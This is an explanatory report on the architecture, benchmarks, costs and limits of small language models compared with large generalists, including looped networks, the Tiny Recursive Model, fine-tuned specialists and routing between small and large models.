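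A second pass can also help a model combine facts. Suppose a model must name the capital of the country where a painter was born. If the layers that store capitals come before the layers that store birthplaces, the model identifies the country only after the layers that store capitals have run. It can then look up the capital on the second pass. In Zhu and colleagues' tests on questions that combined three facts, looped networks needed fewer training examples than ordinary ones.

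Evidence from ordinary text is less clear. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) reports that adding loops had 1.19 times the effect of adding depth on simple reasoning tasks. Schwethelm and colleagues found no consistent difference between looped and ordinary models on reasoning or word problems, though their models may have been too small to show one. They also found that replacing distinct layers with loops harmed knowledge test results less than overall loss. This need not contradict the biography experiment, since a model far from its storage limit can get better at recalling facts without being able to store more of them.

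### A 7-million-parameter puzzle solver

The most extreme example of looping is the Tiny Recursive Model, which Jolicoeur-Martineau built at Samsung (*Less is More*, 2025). It solves grid puzzles, such as Sudoku and ARC-AGI, and isn't a language model. In an ARC-AGI puzzle, the solver sees two or three pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid.

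The model has two layers and 7 million parameters. It keeps a current answer and a separate set of working notes. It updates the notes six times, then uses them to revise the answer. It does this three times before training compares the answer with the solution. It can run the whole process 16 times, which adds up to 672 layers of computation.

The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved in up to two attempts. The language models date from 2025, so the comparison doesn't show how the small model would do against current ones.

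| Model | Parameters | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion | 15.8 | 1.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | unpublished | 37.0 | 4.9 |
| Grok 4 | 1.7 trillion | 66.7 | 16.0 |
| Ordinary network trained on the puzzles | 27 million | 21.0 | 0.0 |
| Tiny Recursive Model | 7 million | 44.6 | 7.8 |

The work won the first-place paper award in a competition based on these puzzles (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026). *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (Glass, Zhang and Swoboda, November 2026) replaced the separate answer and notes with a single list of numbers, some of which change more slowly than others. This raised the two scores by 5.4 and 0.5 points.

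The figure of 7 million leaves out a large lookup table. The model is trained on about 1,000 altered versions of each ARC-AGI puzzle, with different colours or orientations, and the table holds 512 trainable numbers for each version. For 1,000 puzzles, that makes about 512 million numbers, over 70 times as many as the network has. *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025) counts the table separately from the network.

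The model needs the list that goes with each puzzle. Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025), in *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, tested a published version that solved 40% of the puzzles with the correct lists, but none when given the wrong puzzle's list or a blank one. They suggest that each list may act as a small program for its puzzle, which the network runs. It is therefore unclear how the model could handle a new puzzle without further training.

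Roye-Azar and colleagues also found that 10.75 of the 40 percentage points came from solving 1,000 altered versions of each puzzle and taking the most common answer. Repeated revision added less, raising the share of puzzles solved from 38.25% after the first step to 40.5% after the fourth. Practice at revising may still matter during training, even if the finished model reaches most of its correct answers in the first step.

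Scarce data partly explains why such a small network works best here. On a set of hard Sudokus with only 1,000 original training puzzles, the two-layer network solved 87.4%, while a four-layer one with fewer loops and similar computation solved 79.5%. Jolicoeur-Martineau attributes the larger network's lower score to overfitting, where a network learns its training examples too closely to handle new ones well. A language model trained on trillions of tokens has the opposite problem, so the result is weak evidence of how many parameters language needs.

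### Parameters in cheap storage

Mixture-of-experts models have many parameters but use only a few of them at once. *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts* (2026) describes this approach as complementary to looping, because looping improves quality by adding computation at a fixed size, while mixture-of-experts models improve it by adding parameters at a fixed amount of computation. On a phone, a mixture-of-experts model is practical only if its unused parameters can stay out of fast memory.

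Per-layer embeddings, which Google uses in its Gemma 3n models, work this way. Besides the usual word table, the model has one table per layer, each with a short list of numbers for every token. With 30 layers, a vocabulary of 250,000 and 256 numbers per entry, these tables hold 1.9 billion parameters. But the model reads only one row from each table per token, 7,680 numbers in total. As with the Engram table, a phone can keep the tables in slower storage and read a few kilobytes at a time. Partly for this reason, the smaller Gemma 3n model has about 5 billion parameters but can run with about 2 billion in fast memory.

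These extra parameters don't make the model as capable as an ordinary one with 5 billion. A row can give a layer more information about a token, but the row is the same whatever the surrounding text is. It can't hold a fact about a person whose name takes several tokens, unless other layers combine the pieces. Engram avoids this limit by looking up short phrases.

Apple's 2026 on-device model has 20 billion parameters and uses 1 to 4 billion of them at a time. At 4 bits each, all 20 billion take 10 GB, more memory than most phones can spare, while the active ones take 0.5 to 2 GB. Reading the active parameters from storage at 2 GB a second would take 0.25 to 1 second, which is far too slow to do for every token. A design like this can be fast only if the model keeps using the same parameters for many tokens in a row.

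Apple's model is small for some purposes but not others. It runs on a consumer device, so it meets Belcak and colleagues' definition, and it uses only as much computation per token as a small model. But its 20 billion parameters can store far more facts than 3 billion can. If it recalls facts better than an ordinary 3-billion-parameter model, that wouldn't show that the task needs few parameters.

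### Cheaper layers than attention

An attention layer's KV cache grows with the length of the text. Linear attention and state-space layers instead keep a fixed-size summary and update it with each token. A hybrid model uses these in most of its layers and ordinary attention in the rest. If a quarter of the layers use ordinary attention, the KV cache is about a quarter as large as it would be if they all did.

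A fixed summary can lose details. Allen-Zhu used artificial tasks, each testing one ability, to compare ordinary transformers with models that rely on fixed summaries. In one task, the model reads a list of links between items in random order and has to follow a chain of them without writing down the steps. Ordinary transformers could follow chains two to four times as long as the fixed-summary models could. The fixed-summary models did worse because small errors built up each time they compressed or retrieved information, even though their summaries had more than enough room for it.

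The same models stored about 40% more facts than transformers did. However, Allen-Zhu showed the networks each invented biography only 100 times, which leaves them far below their storage limit. The models may therefore learn facts faster than transformers, rather than be able to store more. Allen-Zhu proposes hybrids to combine deep reasoning with efficient inference.

He made this comparison after adding "Canon layers" to all the models. A Canon layer adds to each token's list of numbers a weighted sum of the lists for that token and the three before it. Suppose a text contains "Anna Berlin, Omar Cairo" and later a question about Anna. To answer it, the model needs the list for "Berlin" to include the fact that it follows "Anna". Attention can add this information, but that takes up part of a layer. A Canon layer adds it directly, with only four weights for each position in the list.

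Adding Canon layers let transformers follow chains two to four times as long and improved several other skills by about 30%. It also made a simple form of linear attention perform as well as more elaborate designs. The evidence from real text is more limited. When Allen-Zhu trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, some of these patterns reappeared, but random variation hid many others. All the models failed even at questions that required combining two facts from a short passage. He reports that early results from models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, trained on up to 2 trillion tokens, show a clear advantage for transformers with Canon layers.

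### Architecture compared with data

Gated feed-forward layers, deeper networks, loops and Canon layers make each parameter more useful, as does a shared word table if the developer uses the saved parameters to add more layers. Grouped-query attention and hybrid layers mainly reduce memory use. Per-layer embeddings make better use of fast memory, but probably get less out of each parameter when all parameters are counted.

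In a rough comparison based on MobileLLM's results, improving the design of small models raised scores more than quadrupling their training text. The design changes other than repeating layers raised the average score by 2.4 points at 125 million parameters and 2.5 at 350 million. Training the finished designs on four times as much text added 1.3 and 1.4 points, respectively.

Larger changes in the training data have had larger effects. Yin Li's model, SmolLM and SmolLM2 have similar designs and sizes but were trained on different data, and their average scores differ by up to 7.7 points. Fine-tuning on exercises added 25 points to the smaller phi-1 model's HumanEval score without changing its design. No architectural change measured on ordinary language tasks has had nearly as large an effect.

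## How small specialists compare with large generalists

When a firm compares a small specialist with the large model it might replace, it usually fine-tunes the small model but only prompts the large one. That comparison suits the firm's decision, since it may be unable or unwilling to fine-tune the large model. But the models differ in both size and training, so the result can't show whether the task needs the large model's extra parameters. To find that out, researchers have to fine-tune both models on the same data.

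### Two different comparisons

Suppose a firm measured the accuracy of two models on its own task, each with and without fine-tuning:

| Model | Prompted | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 60% | 91% |
| Large | 86% | 96% |

The small specialist scores five points higher than the prompted large model and five points lower than the fine-tuned large model. If the firm needs 90% accuracy, the large model is bigger than the task requires, but if it needs 95%, only the fine-tuned large model is accurate enough.

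Federico Nanni, a data scientist at Britain's Alan Turing Institute, is generally sceptical of small models outperforming large ones. He told the technology news site The Stack that the fine-tuning used to improve a small model would probably improve a large one even more.

Most published studies compare a fine-tuned small model with a prompted large one. The best-known early example is *LoRA Land* (2024), from the company Predibase. Its researchers fine-tuned ten open models, none larger than 8 billion parameters, separately on each of 31 tasks. The 310 fine-tuned models scored 10 points higher on average than GPT-4, which they only prompted. The tasks included extraction, such as marking the names of people and places in news stories. Extraction should suit small models, because the answer is already in the text.

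### Sorting text into categories

In *Better as Generators Than Classifiers*, Pecher, Cegin and colleagues (2026) tested small models on three text classification tasks in 11 languages, including Welsh, Telugu and English. The models had to decide whether a text was positive or negative, which of seven topics it covered, or which of ten things a user wanted from a virtual assistant. The researchers gave a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters ten real examples, and it generated 200 new ones for each category. Smaller models then used these examples, and the researchers compared them with the Llama model.

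The table shows by how many percentage points the smaller models outperformed the large one. XLM-RoBERTa is an older multilingual model with roughly half a billion parameters.

| Smaller model and method | Languages with little training text | English and German |
|---|---|---|
| XLM-RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 13 | 5 to 6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, examples in the prompt | 15 | 9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 18 | 11 |

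The middle row suggests that much of the gain came from the examples rather than from fine-tuning. Without fine-tuning, Llama 3.1 8B beat a 70-billion-parameter model, nearly nine times its size, because its prompt contained examples and the larger model's didn't. Examples show how similar categories are distinguished in a dataset, and the larger model might have done as well if its prompt had included them too.

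The results for separate tasks fit this explanation. The smaller models gained up to 40 points when classifying requests to a virtual assistant, where the categories are specific to the dataset. When classifying texts as positive or negative, where the categories need little explanation, XLM-RoBERTa scored about 5 points below the large model in English and German.

*How Small Can You Go?*, the study of translation errors, came closer to testing the effect of size fairly because it fine-tuned every model, but its largest model had only 1.7 billion parameters.

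### Calling software tools

A model calls a tool by turning a request such as "turn on the flashlight" into a function name and settings that software can run. FunctionGemma, a model with 270 million parameters that Google released in December 2025, does this on a phone. Fine-tuning on phone commands raised its accuracy from 58% to 85%. Google didn't publish a large model's score on the same commands, so the result shows that fine-tuning helps, but not how the small model compares with a large one.

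An accuracy of 85% is still low for requests that combine several commands. If the errors are independent, the model gets all the commands in a three-command request right 61% of the time. Similar tools also make it harder for the model to choose the right one. For example, "find the meeting with Ana" could mean searching the calendar or the email. *A Guide to Fine-Tuning FunctionGemma* (Ji, 2026) recommends further fine-tuning for such cases.

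In *Small Language Models for Efficient Agentic Tool Calling* (2025), Jhandi, Kazi and colleagues at Amazon fine-tuned OPT-350M, a 350-million-parameter model from 2022, on 187,542 examples from ToolBench, a collection of tasks that use online services. The fine-tuned model passed 77.6% of the test tasks, compared with 26.0% for ChatGPT and at most 30.2% for ToolLLaMA, a 7-billion-parameter model also trained on ToolBench.

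There are good reasons to doubt that the small model was so much better. ChatGPT judged the answers, and the test didn't require the tools to run, so a plausible sequence of calls could pass even if it would have failed when run. The small model's scores also barely depended on difficulty. On the hardest category, which combines several tools, ChatGPT scored only 5%, while the small model scored 80%, slightly above its average. Jhandi and colleagues see this consistency as a sign that the model learned general patterns of tool use, but it could equally mean that the judge rewarded answers in the format of the training data. They acknowledge that performance on other tools is uncertain because the training data closely matched the test.

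Better software around a model can also make up for some of its weaknesses. *EffGen* (2026) presents an agent framework designed for small models. The framework improved task success by an average of 13.2% for models with 1.5 billion parameters and 6.0% for models with 32 billion.

### The same training at five sizes

The Alan Turing Institute's t0 project comes closest to a fair comparison. *Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Lean Language Models* (Chan, Nanni and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that reads a patient's description of symptoms, retrieves five of 989 pages published by Britain's National Health Service, and names the likely condition. It also chooses between self-care, an urgent appointment and the emergency department. The patients are invented, and the researchers don't intend the system to give medical advice.

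GPT-4o wrote 2,000 patient descriptions for training and 1,000 for testing. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models of five sizes on DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning about the training cases. All the models in the table received the same retrieved pages, but the last two were not fine-tuned for the task.

| Model | Correct condition | Correct next step |
|---|---|---|
| t0, 1.5 billion | 53% | 47% |
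| t0, 3 billion | 56% | 48% |
| t0, 7 billion | 54% | 48% |
| t0, 14 billion | 56% | 48% |
| t0, 32 billion | 56% | 51% |
| Qwen2.5 32B, prompted | 54% | 50% |
| DeepSeek-R1, 671 billion, prompted | 56% | 51% |

The 3-billion-parameter model identified conditions as accurately as one ten times its size with the same training. Extra parameters helped a little in choosing the next step, where the largest t0 model was three points ahead. The scores are averages of ten runs, with a standard deviation of about one point.

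Model size might have made a larger difference with better retrieval and a better teacher model. The five retrieved pages included the right condition in only 76% of cases, so no model could score above that. All the t0 models also learned from DeepSeek-R1, which scored only 51% on the next step, while OpenAI's o3-mini reached 56% with the same pages.

In mathematics, however, the same kind of training can make a small model worse. When Chan and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models on DeepSeek-R1's solutions to a small set of problems, the 1.5-billion-parameter model did worse on AIME 2024 than before. Only models with at least 14 billion parameters clearly improved. A model large enough to match symptoms to a page can therefore be too small to learn competition mathematics from the same teacher.

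The large models in these studies are also old by the standards of late 2026. Llama 3 70B, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 all date from January 2025 or earlier. Nanni told The Stack that a model with 1 or 4 billion parameters could perform similarly to GPT-5, but the t0 tests didn't include GPT-5. VibeThinker-3B was compared with more recent models, including Gemini 3 Pro, and came close to them in mathematics but not in science.

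### How many calls a small model could take over

A firm that already runs an agent on a large model needs to know how many of the agent's calls a specialist could handle. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* estimates this for three open-source agents.

| Agent | What it does | Replaceable calls | Calls that still need a large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT | Imitates a software company | 60% | System design, planning, debugging |
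| Open Operator | Automates workflows | 40% | Multi-step reasoning, long conversations |
| Cradle | Operates programs through the screen | 70% | Changing screens, unexpected errors |

These percentages are informed guesses. Belcak and colleagues based them on what each agent uses its model for, and didn't replace any calls to measure the result.

Routine calls tend to be short, so their share of the cost may also be smaller than their share of the calls. Moving 60% of MetaGPT's calls to a small model that costs a tenth as much per token would cut the bill by 54% if those calls used 60% of the tokens, but by only 27% if they used 30%.

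To switch an agent from a large model to small specialists, Belcak and colleagues suggest recording the agent's calls, removing private data, grouping similar requests and fine-tuning a small model for each group. They recommend 10,000 to 100,000 examples, which an agent produces in regular use. The specialist also learns the large model's mistakes from these examples unless someone filters the mistakes out.

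### What a specialist saves

Belcak and colleagues estimate that a model with 70 to 175 billion parameters takes 10 to 30 times as much time, energy and computation to run as one with 7 billion. At two operations per parameter, the smaller model needs 14 billion operations per token and the larger ones need 140 to 350 billion, or 10 to 25 times as many. Their range is therefore about right for models that use all their parameters for each token.

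The saving in computation is much smaller when the large model is a mixture of experts. Kimi K3 needs 15 times as much computation per token as a 7-billion-parameter model, Mistral Large 4 needs 7 times as much, and Inkling-Small needs only 1.7 times as much. The difference in memory is still large, with Inkling-Small needing about 40 times as much.

Prices depend on more than computation. Belcak and colleagues concede that a specialist's hardware is harder to keep in use than a shared generalist's, and that cost estimates often leave out the staff who maintain it. They consider it an open question which is cheaper overall, but expect better scheduling software and falling set-up costs to favour small models.

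Willison lists the price of DeepSeek V4 Flash, a cheap hosted generalist, as $0.14 per million input tokens and $0.27 per million output tokens. At that price, sorting a million of the support emails from earlier would cost about $71, if each email and its instructions take 500 tokens and the answer takes 5.

Fine-tuning a 3-billion-parameter specialist takes very little computation. Three passes over 10,000 emails of 500 tokens each take 2.7 × 10¹⁷ operations, or about half an hour on one chip at the speed of phi-1's training run. Suppose labelling the emails and testing the model costs $5,000 in staff time, and a chip to run the model costs $1 an hour, or $720 a month.

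| Emails per month | Hosted generalist | Specialist on its own chip | Time to recover $5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | $71 | $720 | never |
| 10 million | $714 | $720 | never |
| 20 million | $1,427 | $720 | 7 months |

The chip is idle most of the time. At full speed it could sort 10 million emails in about 60 hours, so a firm that could wait and sort them in batches would pay roughly $60 instead of $720. Here, how fully the firm uses the chip affects the cost more than the size of the model does.

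Falling prices for general models also make a specialist harder to justify. In *Small Models Have Arrived*, calvinfo reports that using a model to research a user's interests and build a personal news page cost about $1 with the previous generation of models and about $0.10 with GPT-5.6 Luna. When the generalist's price falls tenfold, a specialist needs ten times as many requests to break even.

Failed experiments add to the chip time needed to develop a specialist. Fine-tuning the final 32-billion-parameter t0 model took about 80 hours of chip time, but Chan and colleagues used about 3,700 hours across the whole project, which covered all the model sizes and tests.

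Some firms choose small models to keep control of their data. Peter Schneider of the software company Qt Group told The Stack that customers in medicine and defence accept lower-quality code from a model they can run themselves, because they won't send their data to a public cloud.

### Where small models fall behind

The clearest weakness of small models is recalling rare facts. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis tested 41 compressed models small enough to run on a phone. The best of them, with 9 billion parameters, answered only 15% of questions correctly on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. Many of these models did well at tasks that depend less on stored facts. Nanbeige4.2-3B, for example, solved 96% of the problems in MATH-500 and scored 76% on a test of tool calling.

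Small models also struggle with long tasks. Artificial Analysis left out two tests of such work, GDPval-AA v2 and Terminal-Bench 2.1, because small models rarely finish the tasks and score near zero. Siraj and Barbati calculated that small errors accumulate over many steps. But PrismML's newer ternary model, which has 27 billion parameters, scored 60.1 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, and its weights should take up only about 6 GB. Performance on long tasks may therefore depend more on the number of parameters than on their size in gigabytes.

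Phones also limit how long a model can reason. The table shows average scores on Artificial Analysis's five tests when answers could take up to a minute on an iPhone 17 Pro, and when the text could be up to 16,000 or 64,000 tokens long.

| Model | One minute | 16,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5-2.6B | 38 | 63 | 64 |
| Nanbeige4.2-3B | 18 | 63 | 65 |
| Qwen3.5 9B (reasoning) | 14 | 61 | 64 |

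A small model that makes up for its size by writing more loses that advantage when the user won't wait. With a one-minute limit, the best model was LFM2.5-8B-A1B, which scored 47. It activates only about a billion parameters per token, so it can write more in a minute. Nanbeige produces 14 tokens a second on the phone, or about 850 a minute, so the limit cuts off most of its reasoning before it reaches an answer.

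A specialist can also fail on inputs unlike its training data. A model trained to sort emails into eight categories will usually put a legal threat into one of the eight, because every training example belonged to one. A generalist can often follow an instruction to flag anything strange. Fine-tuning can also weaken related skills. In the finished t0 system, Chan and colleagues used their specialist only to interpret the pages. They used the original Qwen2.5 32B to decide when to search, because they found it more consistent at calling tools.

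A specialist's advantage can shrink on difficult inputs, even when it was trained on similar ones. On straightforward patient descriptions, the 32-billion-parameter t0 model chose the right next step 64% of the time, compared with 52% for a general reasoning model of the same size. When patients played down their symptoms, the scores were 47% and 43%, although t0's training data included such patients. These figures come from a single run.

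Tasks also change. If the firm adds a ninth category, someone can describe it in a generalist's prompt the same day, while the specialist needs examples that may not exist yet. Synthetic examples shorten the delay. Pecher and colleagues found that about 50 were often enough for smaller models to match the 70-billion-parameter model. But with 400 examples, human-labelled ones gave results up to 10 points better than synthetic ones, so the firm would still want to collect real emails.

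### The lag behind the frontier

In August 2025, the research group Epoch AI estimated that models able to run on a single gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 matched the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. It warned that they may lag further behind the best models in real use, because developers of small open models are more likely to optimise them for particular tests.

Epoch AI's figures include models of up to about 33 billion parameters, which are too big for a phone. Among the smaller models, a distilled Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters scored 61% on GPQA Diamond in May 2025, one point above Claude 3.5 Sonnet's best result from seven months earlier. On MMLU-Pro, a broad set of exam questions, it scored 74%, the same as GPT-4o a year earlier. By August 2026, Qwen3.5 9B scored 79% on GPQA Diamond in the phone tests, a level Claude 3.7 Sonnet had reached in February 2025.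 The phone-sized model was therefore at most 18 months behind Claude 3.7 Sonnet on GPQA Diamond, although the test conditions differed.

The best open models of any size have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI. The largest open models need a server, so those that fit on one consumer machine must be at least that far behind on the same measure.

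For a fixed task, small models' lag behind large ones matters less each year. Sorting emails into eight categories doesn't get harder when a better generalist appears, so a small model only has to reach the required accuracy once. The lag still matters for tasks whose standard keeps rising, such as writing software in competition with other firms.

### Routing

A firm can use both kinds of model by routing most requests to a small one and the rest to a large one. Google suggests using FunctionGemma this way, with common commands handled on the phone and harder ones sent to a larger model such as Gemma 3 27B.

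If the small model tries every request first, the average cost is:

cost = c_small + p · c_large

Here p is the share of requests that the small model passes on to the large one. If the small model costs a tenth as much as the large one and p is 0.2, the total is 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3 of the cost of using the large model for everything. Making the small model even cheaper helps little, because the total would still be 0.2 if it were free.

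The saving depends on recognising which of the small model's answers are wrong. Suppose the small model answers 900 of 1,000 requests correctly, and the large model would answer all of them correctly. The table compares a perfect router with two imperfect ones, using invented error rates.

| Router | Wrong answers caught | Right answers passed on needlessly | Total passed on | Errors left | Cost |
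|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Moderate | 80 | 180 | 260 | 20 | 0.36 |
| Cautious | 95 | 450 | 545 | 5 | 0.65 |

The cautious router catches 15 more errors but makes 270 more unnecessary calls to the large model. Right answers far outnumber wrong ones, so even a modest rate of false alarms uses up much of the saving.

A simple router forwards a request when the small model declines to answer, but models differ widely in how often they decline. On the factual questions that LFM2.5-2.6B didn't answer correctly in the phone tests, it avoided giving a wrong answer 79% of the time. The two versions of Qwen3.5 9B did so 24% and 1% of the time. A router that relied on refusals would miss about a fifth of LFM's failures and nearly all of the worse Qwen version's.

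Other signals include the probability a model assigns to its answer and whether several attempts agree. Both can fail on unfamiliar inputs, where a specialist may give the same wrong answer every time. A firm can check for this by sending a random sample of the small model's accepted answers to the large model. If it checks 2% of them, the extra cost is under 2% of what it would cost to use the large model for everything. The disagreements also provide new training examples.
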